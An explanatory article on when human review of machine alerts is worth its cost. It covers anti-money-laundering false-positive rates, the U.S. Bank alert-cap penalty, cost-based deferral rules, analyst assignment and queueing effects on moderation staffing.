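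The Dutch paper also describes two uses of machine learning. In one, a model scores every client and raises an alert for each score above a threshold. In the other, a "triage" model rescores alerts raised by rules and automatically closes those it rates as unlikely to be true.

Triage also uses two judgments, but when the rule flags a client and the model doesn't, the system closes the alert instead of sending it to an analyst. Analysts see only the cases that both have flagged. If the platform in the running example worked this way, reviewers would open only 899 posts a day, 90% of them harmful, and would never see the other 190 harmful posts.

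### How many alerts are false

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* gives one of the few counts of both alerts and outcomes. The institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 members. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, which banks must send to the authorities. Roughly 96% of alerts therefore led to no report. This figure is approximate because one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with a referral from an employee. The institute also has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome.

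People usually repeat a figure of 95%, or 90% to 95%, but its origin is unclear. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, credits it to a report by the accounting firm PwC. FF News credits the same range to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* puts the share at over 95% and cites Global Investigations Review, a legal journal, on the billions that banks lose investigating such alerts. The number looks more like industry lore than the finding of one study. The 2017 count supports it for large American banks in that year, but not for every bank, country or type of fraud.

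Official data would settle the matter, but FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, said in 2020 that it still needed information on how banks decide whether alerts are true, according to Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden*. Even the Dutch paper of August 2026 describes the precision of rule-based systems only as typically low, without a figure.

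In the process that PwC (2019) sets out, an alert is a "false positive" if an investigator considers it not suspicious and closes it. Neither closing an alert nor filing a report establishes whether the customer is guilty. In testimony to Congress on behalf of the banking industry, Baer (2017) argued that compliance officers have strong incentives to file "defensive" reports, which protect the bank if a customer later turns out to be a criminal.

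Among the surveyed banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that held for all the reports, only about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The share of false alerts would then be 96% if an alert counts as true when it leads to a report, or 99.8% if it must lead to an inquiry. The median rate of true matches in sanctions screening was even lower, at 0.00004%, or four in ten million.

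A low share of true alerts doesn't prove that the monitoring is bad. One model from the running example would have a precision of 4% if about one case in 700 were harmful. On the same traffic, disagreements between two such models would have a precision of about 0.4%. Planning a disagreement queue around the banks' 4% is therefore probably too optimistic, unless harm is much more common on the platform.

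Public figures on card fraud are scarce, including figures on the share of payments that analysts check by hand. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to detect fraudulent applications to open bank accounts, using synthetic records modelled on real applications. It caught 57.9% of fraud while flagging 5% of legitimate applications. If 1% of applications were fraudulent, the classifier would flag about 5,500 of every 100,000, of which roughly one in ten would be fraudulent, and would miss 421 frauds.

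### Working backwards from staff capacity

Fraud teams often start with the number of cases their staff can review and choose an operating point to match, although in principle an operator would choose the operating point first and then hire enough people to review what it flags. Alves and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a model scores a batch of applications, analysts receive a fraction of the highest-scoring ones, and the bank automatically accepts the rest. *InterFuse* also queues a fixed share of cases, the riskiest 1% of payments.

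If the number of reviews is fixed, the threshold for review changes with the traffic. Capacity limits apply to each day or shift, as Alves and colleagues point out, so reviewers can't use spare time on a quiet Sunday for Monday's cases. An application that would have been reviewed on Sunday may go through without review on Monday because more suspicious ones arrived that day.

The effect on detection is easiest to see with one model from the running example and the same bell curves as before. Here reviewers examine every post that the model flags:

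| False-flag rate | Posts flagged for review | Share that are harmful | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,870 | 23% | 100 |
| 1% | 1,790 | 45% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 628 | 84% | 471 |

As capacity shrinks, the share of false alerts falls. A manager who judged the system by that share would choose the bottom row, which misses almost half of the harmful posts. The share of harmful posts just below the threshold is a more useful measure. For a team working at the bottom row, 271 of the next 1,162 posts (23%) are harmful, which is a strong argument for hiring.

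U.S. Bank ran a test of this kind and then stopped it. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how the bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, with caps on the six of its 22 rules that generated the most alerts. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and still only 30 in 2012, despite having over $340 billion in assets. In a 2009 memo, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin".

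From 2007 the bank also had investigators examine samples of cases just below the caps. In the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed led to a suspicious activity report. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the tests regularly found that more than 25% of transactions, and as many as 80%, should have led to one. Across the 19 surveyed banks, about 4% of all alerts did. The cases U.S. Bank ignored were therefore much more suspicious than those other banks paid people to review. The bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps.

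Other limits had similar effects. Once an account had triggered an alert, the bank's rules raised no new alert on it for 90 days, however suspicious its later activity. A 2013 review of only three rules estimated that this had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. When the bank later reanalysed six months of activity, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports. This 8.8% yield was lower than in the samples, as expected further below the threshold, but still about twice the ratio at the surveyed banks.

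The bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and FinCEN also penalised an executive whom subordinates and regulators had warned about the caps. The Dutch Banking Association does tell banks to consider alert volumes and the capacity of investigation teams when they set thresholds, but together with their appetite for risk and their legal duties. U.S. Bank set its caps according to staffing and ignored its own evidence of what it was missing. FinTech Global's *Why Merrill Lynch’s $7.5m penalty should worry AML teams* (2026) advised firms to test transactions that raised no alert and to document how each threshold change affects alert volumes.

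A team with limited capacity can also choose more carefully who reviews what. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) notes that research on deferral has mostly ignored limits on people's time. Its method estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly, then divides the alerts between the analysts and a model to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The method reduced that cost by an average of 8.4%, though only in simulations with synthetic analysts.

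A disagreement queue is harder to cap than a single-score queue because disagreement alone doesn't rank the cases. If the platform in the running example can review only 2,000 of its 5,942 daily alarms and picks them at random, reviewers will see about 61 of the 180 harmful posts. The operator then needs a default for the unreviewed posts. Leaving them up lets about 119 harmful ones through, while removing them takes down about 3,800 harmless ones. Ranking the alarms by the models' average score should do better than picking at random, but the operator would then be choosing a threshold on a single score again.

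## When a human review is worth its cost

A review is worth paying for if it costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) introduced this idea for pattern-recognition machines. A classifier may decline to answer, or "reject" a case, at a fixed cost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that it should reject a case if the expected cost of answering is higher.

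With two possible answers and a cost of 1 for any mistake, the rule becomes a pair of cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where the classifier answers if one answer has a probability above 80% and otherwise rejects the case. If rejection costs more than 0.5, the classifier should always answer, because its more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

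In this form, the rule counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad and does not account for what happens after a case goes to a reviewer. On a platform, missing a harmful post may do far more harm than removing a harmless one, and the reviewer can also be wrong.

### The rule for one disputed post

Let p be the chance that a post is harmful, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a wrongful removal, r the price of a review and a the reviewer's accuracy. The expected costs are:

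- leaving the post up: pM
- removing it: (1 − p)F
- reviewing it: r + (1 − a)(pM + (1 − p)F)

The last line assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on harmful and harmless posts. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula. A review is worthwhile if it costs less than either automatic action.

Suppose that in the running example a miss costs $100, a wrongful removal costs $5, a review costs $1 and reviewers are right 95% of the time. About 3.03% of disputed posts are harmful, so leaving one up costs $3.03 on average and removing it costs $4.85. Reviewing it costs $1 + 0.05 × ($3.03 + $4.85) = $1.39, about $1.64 less than leaving it up.

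That is the average disputed post. If the models' scores give a separate chance of harm for each post, the savings vary widely:

| Chance of harm | Leave up | Remove | Review | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 | $4.95 | $1.30 | −$0.30 |
| 3% | $3.00 | $4.85 | $1.39 | $1.61 |
| 5% | $5.00 | $4.75 | $1.49 | $3.26 |
| 20% | $20.00 | $4.00 | $2.20 | $1.80 |
| 50% | $50.00 | $2.50 | $3.63 | −$1.13 |

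A human review is worth its cost when a post's chance of harm is between about 1.3% and 38%. It saves the most at 4.8%, where leaving the post up and removing it have the same expected cost. The platform should remove a post with a 50% chance of harm without review, even though uncertainty is highest there, because a wrongful removal costs only $5, while a reviewer who wrongly clears the post costs the platform $100.

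At a base rate of 0.1%, only 0.3% of disputed posts are harmful. Leaving a disputed post up costs the platform 31 cents on average, so a $1 review costs more than it saves, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Reviewing the whole queue would cost about $5,600 a day more than leaving the posts up. At these prices, reviewing every disputed post is worth the cost only if the base rate is between about 0.4% and 17%.

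The threshold for review also depends on how much a mistake would cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for fields that software reads from financial documents. If a review costs $1 and leaves a 5% chance of error, a field where a mistake costs $100 needs review whenever the software is less than 94% likely to be right. For a $5 mistake the threshold is 75%, and for a $1 mistake a review is never worth its cost.

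In fraud detection, a review can annoy an honest customer, who may then buy less or need a coupon. *FraudFox* (2026), which selects online orders to investigate, includes this cost along with the value of the order. The simple rule also leaves out the cost of waiting for a decision.

All these rules depend on good estimates of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the running example, reviewing a post with an estimated 3% chance of harm should save $1.61 on average, but if the true chance is 1%, the review loses an average of 30 cents.

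### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Solving the same inequality for a gives the break-even accuracy. For the average disputed post, this is 1 − (3.03 − 1)/7.88, or about 74%, when a review costs $1, and 93% when it costs $2.50. Above $2.64 per review, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time costs more than they save, and above $3.03 even a perfect reviewer does.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a reviewer's value. Someone who approved every disputed post without reading it would be right 97% of the time but would catch no harmful posts and so save nothing. The reviewers who are 95% accurate make more mistakes but catch 171 of the 180 harmful posts. They also wrongly remove 288 harmless ones, so most of the posts they take down are harmless. An operator needs to measure separately how often reviewers miss harmful posts and how often they remove harmless ones.

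Yu and colleagues derive a break-even point for accuracy instead of cost. Review raises the share of correct decisions only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. Their test used a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 units, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1.

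The model was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days, and on 93.05% of the days that the policy sent for review. The policy selects days when an error would be expensive, which aren't necessarily days when an error is likely. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the system's overall accuracy to 91.3%, and those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%, so the break-even point lies where the formula predicts. But the reviewers' errors were assigned at random, so the test checks the arithmetic and provides little evidence about how human reviewers would perform.

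The unreviewed model cost about 2.6 units a day, but it predicted a warm day only if the probability was above 50%, a poor threshold when a miss costs 33 times as much as a false alarm. With a better threshold and no reviewers, the cost was 0.596. The paper's own policy, with perfect reviewers checking 44% of days, cost 0.567, only 5% less. With reviewers who were 70% accurate, the cost was 1.56, which is a saving only against the model with the 50% threshold, and overall accuracy fell to 84%.

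The fair comparison is therefore between human review and the best automatic rule. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes this comparison when deriving a break-even price for review. Its automatic rule acts when the chance of harm exceeds F/(M + F), which is 4.8% in the running example.

### What the second model is worth

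The platform's total daily costs show whether reviewing disagreements is better than reviewing one model's uncertain cases. The table includes the costs of misses, wrongful removals and reviews, but not of computing. The second row assumes accurate probabilities and the same bell curves as before.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no review | 0 | $24,850 |
| One model, review if chance of harm is 1.3% to 38% | 4,847 | $15,320 |
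| Two models, disputed posts stay up | 0 | $19,450 |
| Two models, review disputed posts | 5,942 | $9,730 |
| Two models with error correlation 0.5, review disputed posts | 2,971 | $17,290 |

When the two models' errors are independent, the second model saves about $5,600 a day compared with the best use of one model, so it is worth running if it costs less than 5.6 cents a case. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than one model whose uncertain cases go to reviewers. Each review of a disputed post still saves $1.64, but silent errors cost about $13,100 a day.

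The table somewhat understates how well the pairs could perform, since a system with two models could also use their scores. It may also overstate how well the single model would perform, since that model has to identify posts with a 1.3% chance of harm.

### Choosing cases when reviews are limited

An operator with a fixed staff has already paid for the reviewers' time, so another review costs nothing extra until the shift is full. After that, its cost is the saving lost on the case it displaces. Yu and colleagues prove that the best policy is to review cases in order of expected saving, highest first, until the staff reach capacity or no remaining case is expected to produce a saving. Each review's expected saving is then no larger than the one before, so the curve of expected total cost against number of reviews is convex, falling more slowly as reviews are added.

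In the running example, reviewing 2,000 randomly chosen disputed posts would save about $3,270, compared with $9,720 for reviewing all the disputed posts. Ranking the posts should save more than choosing them at random, but ranking them by chance of harm would put the wrong posts first. At the prices above, a post with a 5% chance of harm should come before one with a 20% chance, and a post with a 50% chance should not be in the queue.

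*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that when review capacity is fixed, only the order of the scores matters. A system that overstates every risk can still choose the same cases as an accurate one, as long as it ranks them in the same order. Accurate probabilities matter when the operator decides how many reviewers to hire.

Ranking cases better can greatly reduce the number that need human review. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked a language model's account of each patient's successive treatments. Reaching a 5% error rate required reviewing 44.6% of patients under the paper's own ranking, 62.2% when patients were ranked by the model's stated confidence, and 81.9% in random order. The model's confidence mostly reflected the length of a patient's treatment history.

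More elaborate signals do not always help. Yu and colleagues trained an error predictor on six groups of signals, including disagreement between models. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But Chow's rule, using only the original model's probability, cost 0.416 units a day, compared with 0.567 for the error predictor, and sent fewer days to review. The predictor had to identify whether the risk on an apparently safe day was above 1%, and it was trained on only 1,195 days. Dropping any one group of signals, including disagreement, changed the cost by at most 0.011. A model that used only the month was more accurate than the main model, so the task was fairly easy and may not represent harder ones.

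Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that answers should not be ranked for review by chance of error alone if reviewers cannot fix every error they see. Their score multiplies the chance of error by its severity and by how easily it can be corrected from the available evidence, then divides by the cost of review. They tested the score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144.

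Even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%, but reviewers could correct about 102 errors with the value ranking and only about 43 with the risk ranking. After correction, 71.6% of the wrong answers remained with the value ranking, compared with 88.1% with the risk ranking.

This result is partly due to the benchmark's design, in which a fixed rule for each type of error decided whether a correction was possible. The value ranking caught nearly all the altered numbers but none of the claims that overstated their scope, and it left more severe errors behind. A real reviewer could also block an answer without knowing how to correct it. A simpler form of the argument applies to moderation, where reviewing a likely error is a poor use of a review if the reviewer is no better than the model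 at that kind of case.

Operators who cannot put a price on a mistake can set a reliability target and look for the cheapest way to meet it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for audits of hospital records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To show on fresh cases that the whole system met a 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 would be cheaper to supervise despite being slightly less accurate.

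The proof of diminishing returns assumes that one review does not affect the value of another. This assumption fails if reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows, as *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes.

### A measured trade-off: "Fail Fast, or Ask"

In Zellinger and Thomson's test of Qwen3, the model alone got 14 of the 500 problems wrong, and about 38 human answers removed 9 to 12 of those errors (the paper gives the remaining error rate as both 0.5% and 1%). If the person never errs, human review is worth its cost when a wrong answer costs more than three or four times as much as a human answer.

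Sending more problems to humans brought diminishing returns for DeepSeek R1. The model got 29 problems (5.8%) wrong. Sending 7.5% of problems to humans removed about 11 of these errors, and each correction took a little over three human answers. Raising the share to 20% removed only about six more, at roughly 11 human answers per correction.

If the reviewer got one in ten of Qwen3's 38 problems wrong, they would reintroduce about four errors. Zellinger and Thomson warn that people may struggle with the same questions as the model and suggest choosing experts by their performance on hard questions.

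In the "fail fast" part of the design, a quicker model, Llama 3.1 405B, sees each question first and can answer it, pass it to the reasoning model or send it straight to a person. When Llama handled 60% of questions without the reasoning model, DeepSeek's system became 37% faster and 46% cheaper. But accuracy on the questions the models answered, averaged across deferral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 96% to 91%. The saving was about 3.6 cents a question, so leaving aside the value of speed, it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer cost less than about 70 cents. The system saved less time than expected because the reasoning model received the harder questions, which take it longer.

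### Assigning alerts to different analysts

So far we have assumed that every reviewer is equally accurate, but some analysts are better than others, and better at some kinds of case. Suppose analyst A has a 95% chance of judging one alert correctly and a 90% chance on a second, while analyst B's chances are 90% and 60%. Each has time for only one alert. If A takes the first and B the second, they can expect to make 1.55 correct decisions between them, compared with 1.80 if they swap.

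Alves and colleagues built *FiFAR* to test assignment methods on this problem. It pairs synthetic bank-account applications with the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. A formula sets each analyst's chance of error from the application's details and, for many analysts, the fraud model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on that score, some consider only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take from a batch, and varies batch size and the number of absent analysts. Together these settings produce 300 test scenarios.

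The first results did not favour optimised assignment over random assignment. The tests weighted a missed fraud about 19 times as heavily as a wrongful rejection, and lower scores were better. The fraud model alone scored 918. Declining the riskiest 5% of applications and assigning the next riskiest at random to a mixed team scored 746 to 768. Predicting each analyst's errors and optimising the assignments scored 765 to 789. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts miss them.

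Optimised assignment beat random assignment when every analyst on the team had simple habits, such as relying on few details. The lowest cost, 682, came from a team of analysts biased against older applicants. With that team, the wrongful-rejection rate in one age group was about four times the rate in the other, compared with three times for the model alone. A system that minimises cost will not correct such a bias unless the operator makes fairness part of the goal.

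DeCCaF, the later method of Alves and colleagues, reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It needs a decision from only one analyst on each past alert, and it gives more weight to costlier mistakes when it estimates the chance of fraud and each analyst's accuracy.

The tests of DeCCaF used teams of nine synthetic analysts in six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three cost ratios. In a typical scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.63 for a competing method and 3.4 for DeCCaF. DeCCaF was the best method in five scenarios, but it did no better than random assignment in the one that combined the lower alert rate with the costliest missed frauds. Across all six scenarios, its advantage over random assignment ranged from about 1% to 19%.

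These tests measure how well a method divides up reviews that the bank has already paid for. They include no price per review, and they require the classifier and each analyst to handle roughly a tenth of the alerts. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, points out that they also leave out deadlines and irreversible actions.

Learning which experts are good at which cases can be expensive, because many methods need every expert's answer to every training case. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, matched the usual accuracy with less than 40% of those answers. Assigning cases by skill can also distort performance reviews, because the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and appear to get worse. Alves and colleagues propose regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new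 training data.

Synthetic analysts cannot show whether human review is worth its cost. Alves and colleagues generated the DeCCaF analysts on the assumption that their decisions would, on average, cost less than rejecting every alert, so part of the benefit of review was assumed. The formula that generates the decisions also gives each analyst stable strengths and weaknesses that a model can learn. Real analysts may be less predictable, change with experience or respond to how their employer measures them. A bank would need decisions from its own analysts, checked against confirmed outcomes, to know whether matching people to cases could save it close to 8%.

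## Queues, delay and staffing

Under the rule for pricing a single review, every review costs the same. That suits a contractor paid by the case, but a salaried team can do only so many reviews in an hour. Once the team is busy, each new case makes other cases wait, and harmful posts may stay up in the meantime. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) argue that for a fixed team, the true burden of a review is this delay rather than the wage.

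### Why waits grow so quickly

Load is the amount of review work that arrives divided by the amount the reviewers can do in the same time. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* gives the formula as λr/(kμ), where λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, r is the share sent to a person, k is the number of reviewers, and μ is the number of reviews each can finish per hour.

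Even when the load is below 1 and the backlog can't grow without limit, cases wait because they arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. A common textbook model assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, with many short reviews and a few long ones. In this model, the mean wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by load/(1 − load). That is 4 average review times at 80% load, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

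An extra case also delays the cases behind it. Differentiating the total waiting time shows that it adds load/(1 − load)² review times to the waits of other cases. If a review takes two minutes, the figures are:

| Load | Mean wait, one reviewer | Delay that one extra case causes to others | Mean wait, ten reviewers with a shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 minutes | 40 minutes | 25 seconds |
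| 90% | 18 minutes | 3 hours | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 12 hours 40 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

If a harmful post in the running example does its $100 of harm evenly over 24 hours, and disputed posts stay up until someone reviews them, each hour of waiting costs 12.6 cents for the average disputed post. With one reviewer, the delay from an extra review costs about 10 cents at 80% load and $1.68 at 95% load. At 95% load, a $1 review therefore costs $2.68 in total. This is slightly above the $2.64 break-even cost for the average disputed post when reviewers are right 95% of the time.

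The last column of the table shows the benefit of pooling. When each reviewer has a separate queue, one can sit idle while cases pile up for another. With a shared queue, a case waits only if every reviewer is busy, and the Erlang C formula gives the probability of that:

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)! + X)

Here a is the load multiplied by the number of reviewers k, and X is aᵏ/(k!(1 − load)). The mean wait is C/(k(1 − load)) review times. For ten reviewers at 90% load, C is 0.67, so the mean wait is 0.67 review times, compared with nine for a single reviewer at the same load. A platform that divides its reviewers by language or topic loses part of this reduction in waiting time.

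Waits also depend on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a general formula for the wait in a single queue: load/(1 − load) × mean review time × (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. If every review took exactly two minutes, c would be 0 and the waits in the one-reviewer column would halve.

Rework can lengthen waits even when average handling time falls. Suppose a reviewer at 80% load gets an AI tool that drafts decisions. Checking a draft takes one minute instead of two, but 2% of drafts contain errors that later take the same reviewer another 40 minutes to deal with, for instance on appeal. The average work per post falls from 2 minutes to 1.8, which a manager tracking only handling time would record as an improvement, but the mean wait triples from 8 minutes to about 25.

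### Staffing the running example

At two minutes each, the platform's 5,942 daily alarms take 198 hours to review. If a reviewer manages six productive hours a day, that work fully occupies 33 people, leaving them no spare time to catch up after a busy day or a colleague's illness. Keeping reviewers busy 85% of the time requires 233 hours, or 39 people. Spread around the clock, those hours put about ten reviewers on duty at once, and an alarm waits roughly 40 seconds on average.

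Suppose alarms rise by 10%, to 6,536 a day, as they would if one model's false-flag rate rose from 3% to just over 3.6%. The team of 33 can do 5,940 reviews a day, so 596 alarms are left over every day. The backlog reaches about 4,200 posts after a week and about 17,900 after 30 days, when a new post joining the back of the queue waits about three full days. The team of 39 can do 7,020 reviews a day, so its load rises to 93% and its mean wait to a little over two minutes.

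If a two-minute review costs $1, six extra reviewers cost $1,080 a day. On an ordinary day they raise the cost of each review from $1 to $1.18. At the higher volume they pay for themselves, because reviewing the 596 extra alarms prevents about $1,570 of expected losses. The calculation assumes alarms arrive at the same average rate all day. A real platform has busy and quiet hours, so it would need to match its shifts to them or accept longer waits at the peaks.

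An operator who cannot hire more reviewers can cap their work instead. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a rule that allows a fixed amount of review time, K, in each period and carries over the rest. The new backlog is the old backlog plus new work minus K, or zero if that is negative. The cap protects reviewers from overwork, but the backlog stays bounded only if the operator also limits what enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes adjusting the entry threshold, the allowance and a charge for exceeding the allowance. A moderation platform can't easily charge for disagreements between its own models, but it can send fewer of them to reviewers.

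### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when a system should stop adding cases to the queue. In their model, a language model answers a question, and the system either accepts the answer or defers the question to human experts. The queue changes from one round to the next as follows:

B(t + 1) = max(0, B(t) + A(t) − C(t))

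B(t) is the number of questions waiting at the start of round t. A(t) is 1 if the system defers the new question and 0 if it doesn't, and C(t) is the number of questions the experts can finish in that round. The system pays three costs:

- a holding cost in every round for each question in the queue
- a fixed review cost for each deferral
- an error cost each time it accepts a wrong answer.

The best policy defers a question only if the expected error cost exceeds the review cost plus the future costs of adding one more question to the queue. Congestion grows with the backlog, so when the queue is long, an answer has to be less reliable to justify deferral.

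In the main tests, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and holding a question for one round cost 0.03. The queue could hold eight questions, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one in each round. In the final round, if the queue is empty, the rule defers an answer that is less than 69% likely to be right. This threshold drops to 44% with three questions waiting and 9% with seven. Thresholds are lower still earlier in the run, because adding a question to the queue can also delay questions that have not yet arrived.

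For the platform's disputed posts, a $1 review with no congestion is worthwhile when the chance of harm is between about 1.3% and 38%. If each review also adds $2 in delay costs, the range narrows to between 3.4% and 18%. If the delay costs more than about $3.30 per review, no post is worth sending to a reviewer.

Saketos and colleagues tested their method on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical examination questions, using three small Qwen models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the system used the level of agreement among the answers as its confidence signal. The system was not given the accuracy of answers at each level of agreement, so it had to estimate this from the questions that the experts reviewed. The tests measured regret, the extra cost compared with the best policy that has these accuracies from the start.

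A variant of the queue-aware method had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In eight combinations, methods that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times as much regret. These ratios are large partly because the better method's regret was close to zero, but the difference also mattered in absolute terms. When Qwen3-4B answered the medical questions and the experts had a 20% chance of finishing a question in each round, ignoring the queue added at least 0.17 to the average cost of a question, or about two thirds of the price of a review. The queue was full in 41% to 56% of rounds. When experts finished every deferred question before the next one arrived, taking the queue into account made no difference.

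Agreement was a poor guide to correctness on the medical questions. Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. A version of the system that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best method on this dataset.

In a simulation, a shorter queue came with lower accuracy. Raising the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the average queue from 2.8 questions to 0.2, the share of questions deferred from 50% to 23%, and the share answered correctly from 91% to 81%.

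These accuracy figures count every deferred question as correct, because the model assumes experts are always right. If they got one in ten wrong, accuracy would be about 86% with the long queue and 79% with the short one, and the advantage of deferring more would shrink from ten percentage points to between seven and eight. The model also assumes experts stay equally careful as the backlog grows, although Bartolucci and Vivo show that congestion gives reviewers a reason to check less. Finally, it applies the same penalty to every waiting question, whereas on a platform most of the harm from waiting comes from the few harmful posts.

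Wang and Rachev prove a similar result for a pool of experts. They add that if the model becomes less reliable, for example because users have changed how they write, the system should lower its threshold and send more cases to people, even as the queue fills. This conflicts with raising the threshold in response to a longer queue, and a decline in the model's accuracy can easily trigger both adjustments. Their proof also shows that beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no threshold can keep both the error rate and the queue under control, so the operator needs more reviewers or a better model.

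### Deciding what to remove, what to review and in what order

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model harm that builds up while a post is visible. When a post arrives, the system keeps it up or removes it, whichever has the lower expected loss, and this decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. The system also decides whether to queue the post for review and, whenever a reviewer becomes free, which post to assign next.

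To decide whether to queue a post, the system estimates the expected loss per period from relying on the automatic decision and multiplies it by the number of periods in which people will still view the post. It queues the post if the result, scaled by a constant, is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting. A backlog of text posts therefore raises the threshold for the next text post but not for a video. Reviewers work on the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, taking the oldest post first.

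An example in the paper shows why a platform should not send every post to human reviewers. One post arrives in each period, and a single reviewer takes two periods on average to check one. The reviewer can check at most half of the posts, so about half of the possible loss is unavoidable. With no review, the platform suffers the whole loss. If it queues every post, it still suffers at least two thirds of it, because the queue grows until most posts have had all their views before anyone checks them.

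Lykouris and Weng also simulated a team that drops from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time and can handle about 63% of posts overall. Their rule stayed close to an idealised benchmark with no review delays. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to the current number of arrivals and reviewers but ignored how many posts were already waiting.

Compared with the method of Saketos and colleagues, this rule needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing, and it gives more weight to posts that people will keep viewing for a long time. Both models assume that reviewers make no mistakes. The ordering rule can also fail when the system has to learn which posts are harmful. In one simulation, the queue of text posts was always longer than the queue of videos, so nobody reviewed a video and the system never learned that 95% of the videos were harmful. Lykouris and Weng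 fix this by occasionally giving priority to a post of a type on which the system has little data.

### What waiting costs in practice

How much harm a delayed review allows depends on how soon people see the post. Lykouris and Weng assume that a post does equal harm in every period of its life. If views are spread evenly over a week, a review after three days still prevents 57% of the harm. If half of the remaining views arrive every six hours, a review after three days prevents about 0.02%, and even a three-hour wait lets 29% of the harm happen. Interest in most posts presumably fades, so assuming equal harm probably makes late reviews look more useful than they are.

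If views fade rapidly, then after a month of higher volume the team of 33 reviewers would be judging posts that few people were still reading, at a cost of almost $6,000 a day. The team would do better to drop the 596 least valuable alarms each day and review the rest promptly. Even reviewing the newest posts first would prevent more harm than working through the backlog in order.

Some payments leave no time for human review. European Union rules require instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds, so a two-minute review comes too late even if the queue is empty. A slow second model can miss the deadline too. In tests by Zellinger and Thomson, reasoning models averaged 68 to 126 seconds on a hard mathematics problem. If two fast models disagree about an instant transfer, the bank has to block it or let it through, and an analyst can only review that decision afterwards. An online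 shop has more time because it can review an order before shipping it.

Many hospitals now use AI to move urgent scans up the radiologist's worklist. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites Momin and colleagues' review of 38 studies, in which AI shortened mean turnaround by 12.3 minutes for blood clots in the lung, 20.5 minutes for stroke, 4.3 minutes for bleeding in the skull and 29.7 minutes for chest diseases. Systems that reordered the list cut turnaround by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for those that only displayed a notification. This suggests that a warning helps little if the scan keeps its place in the queue.

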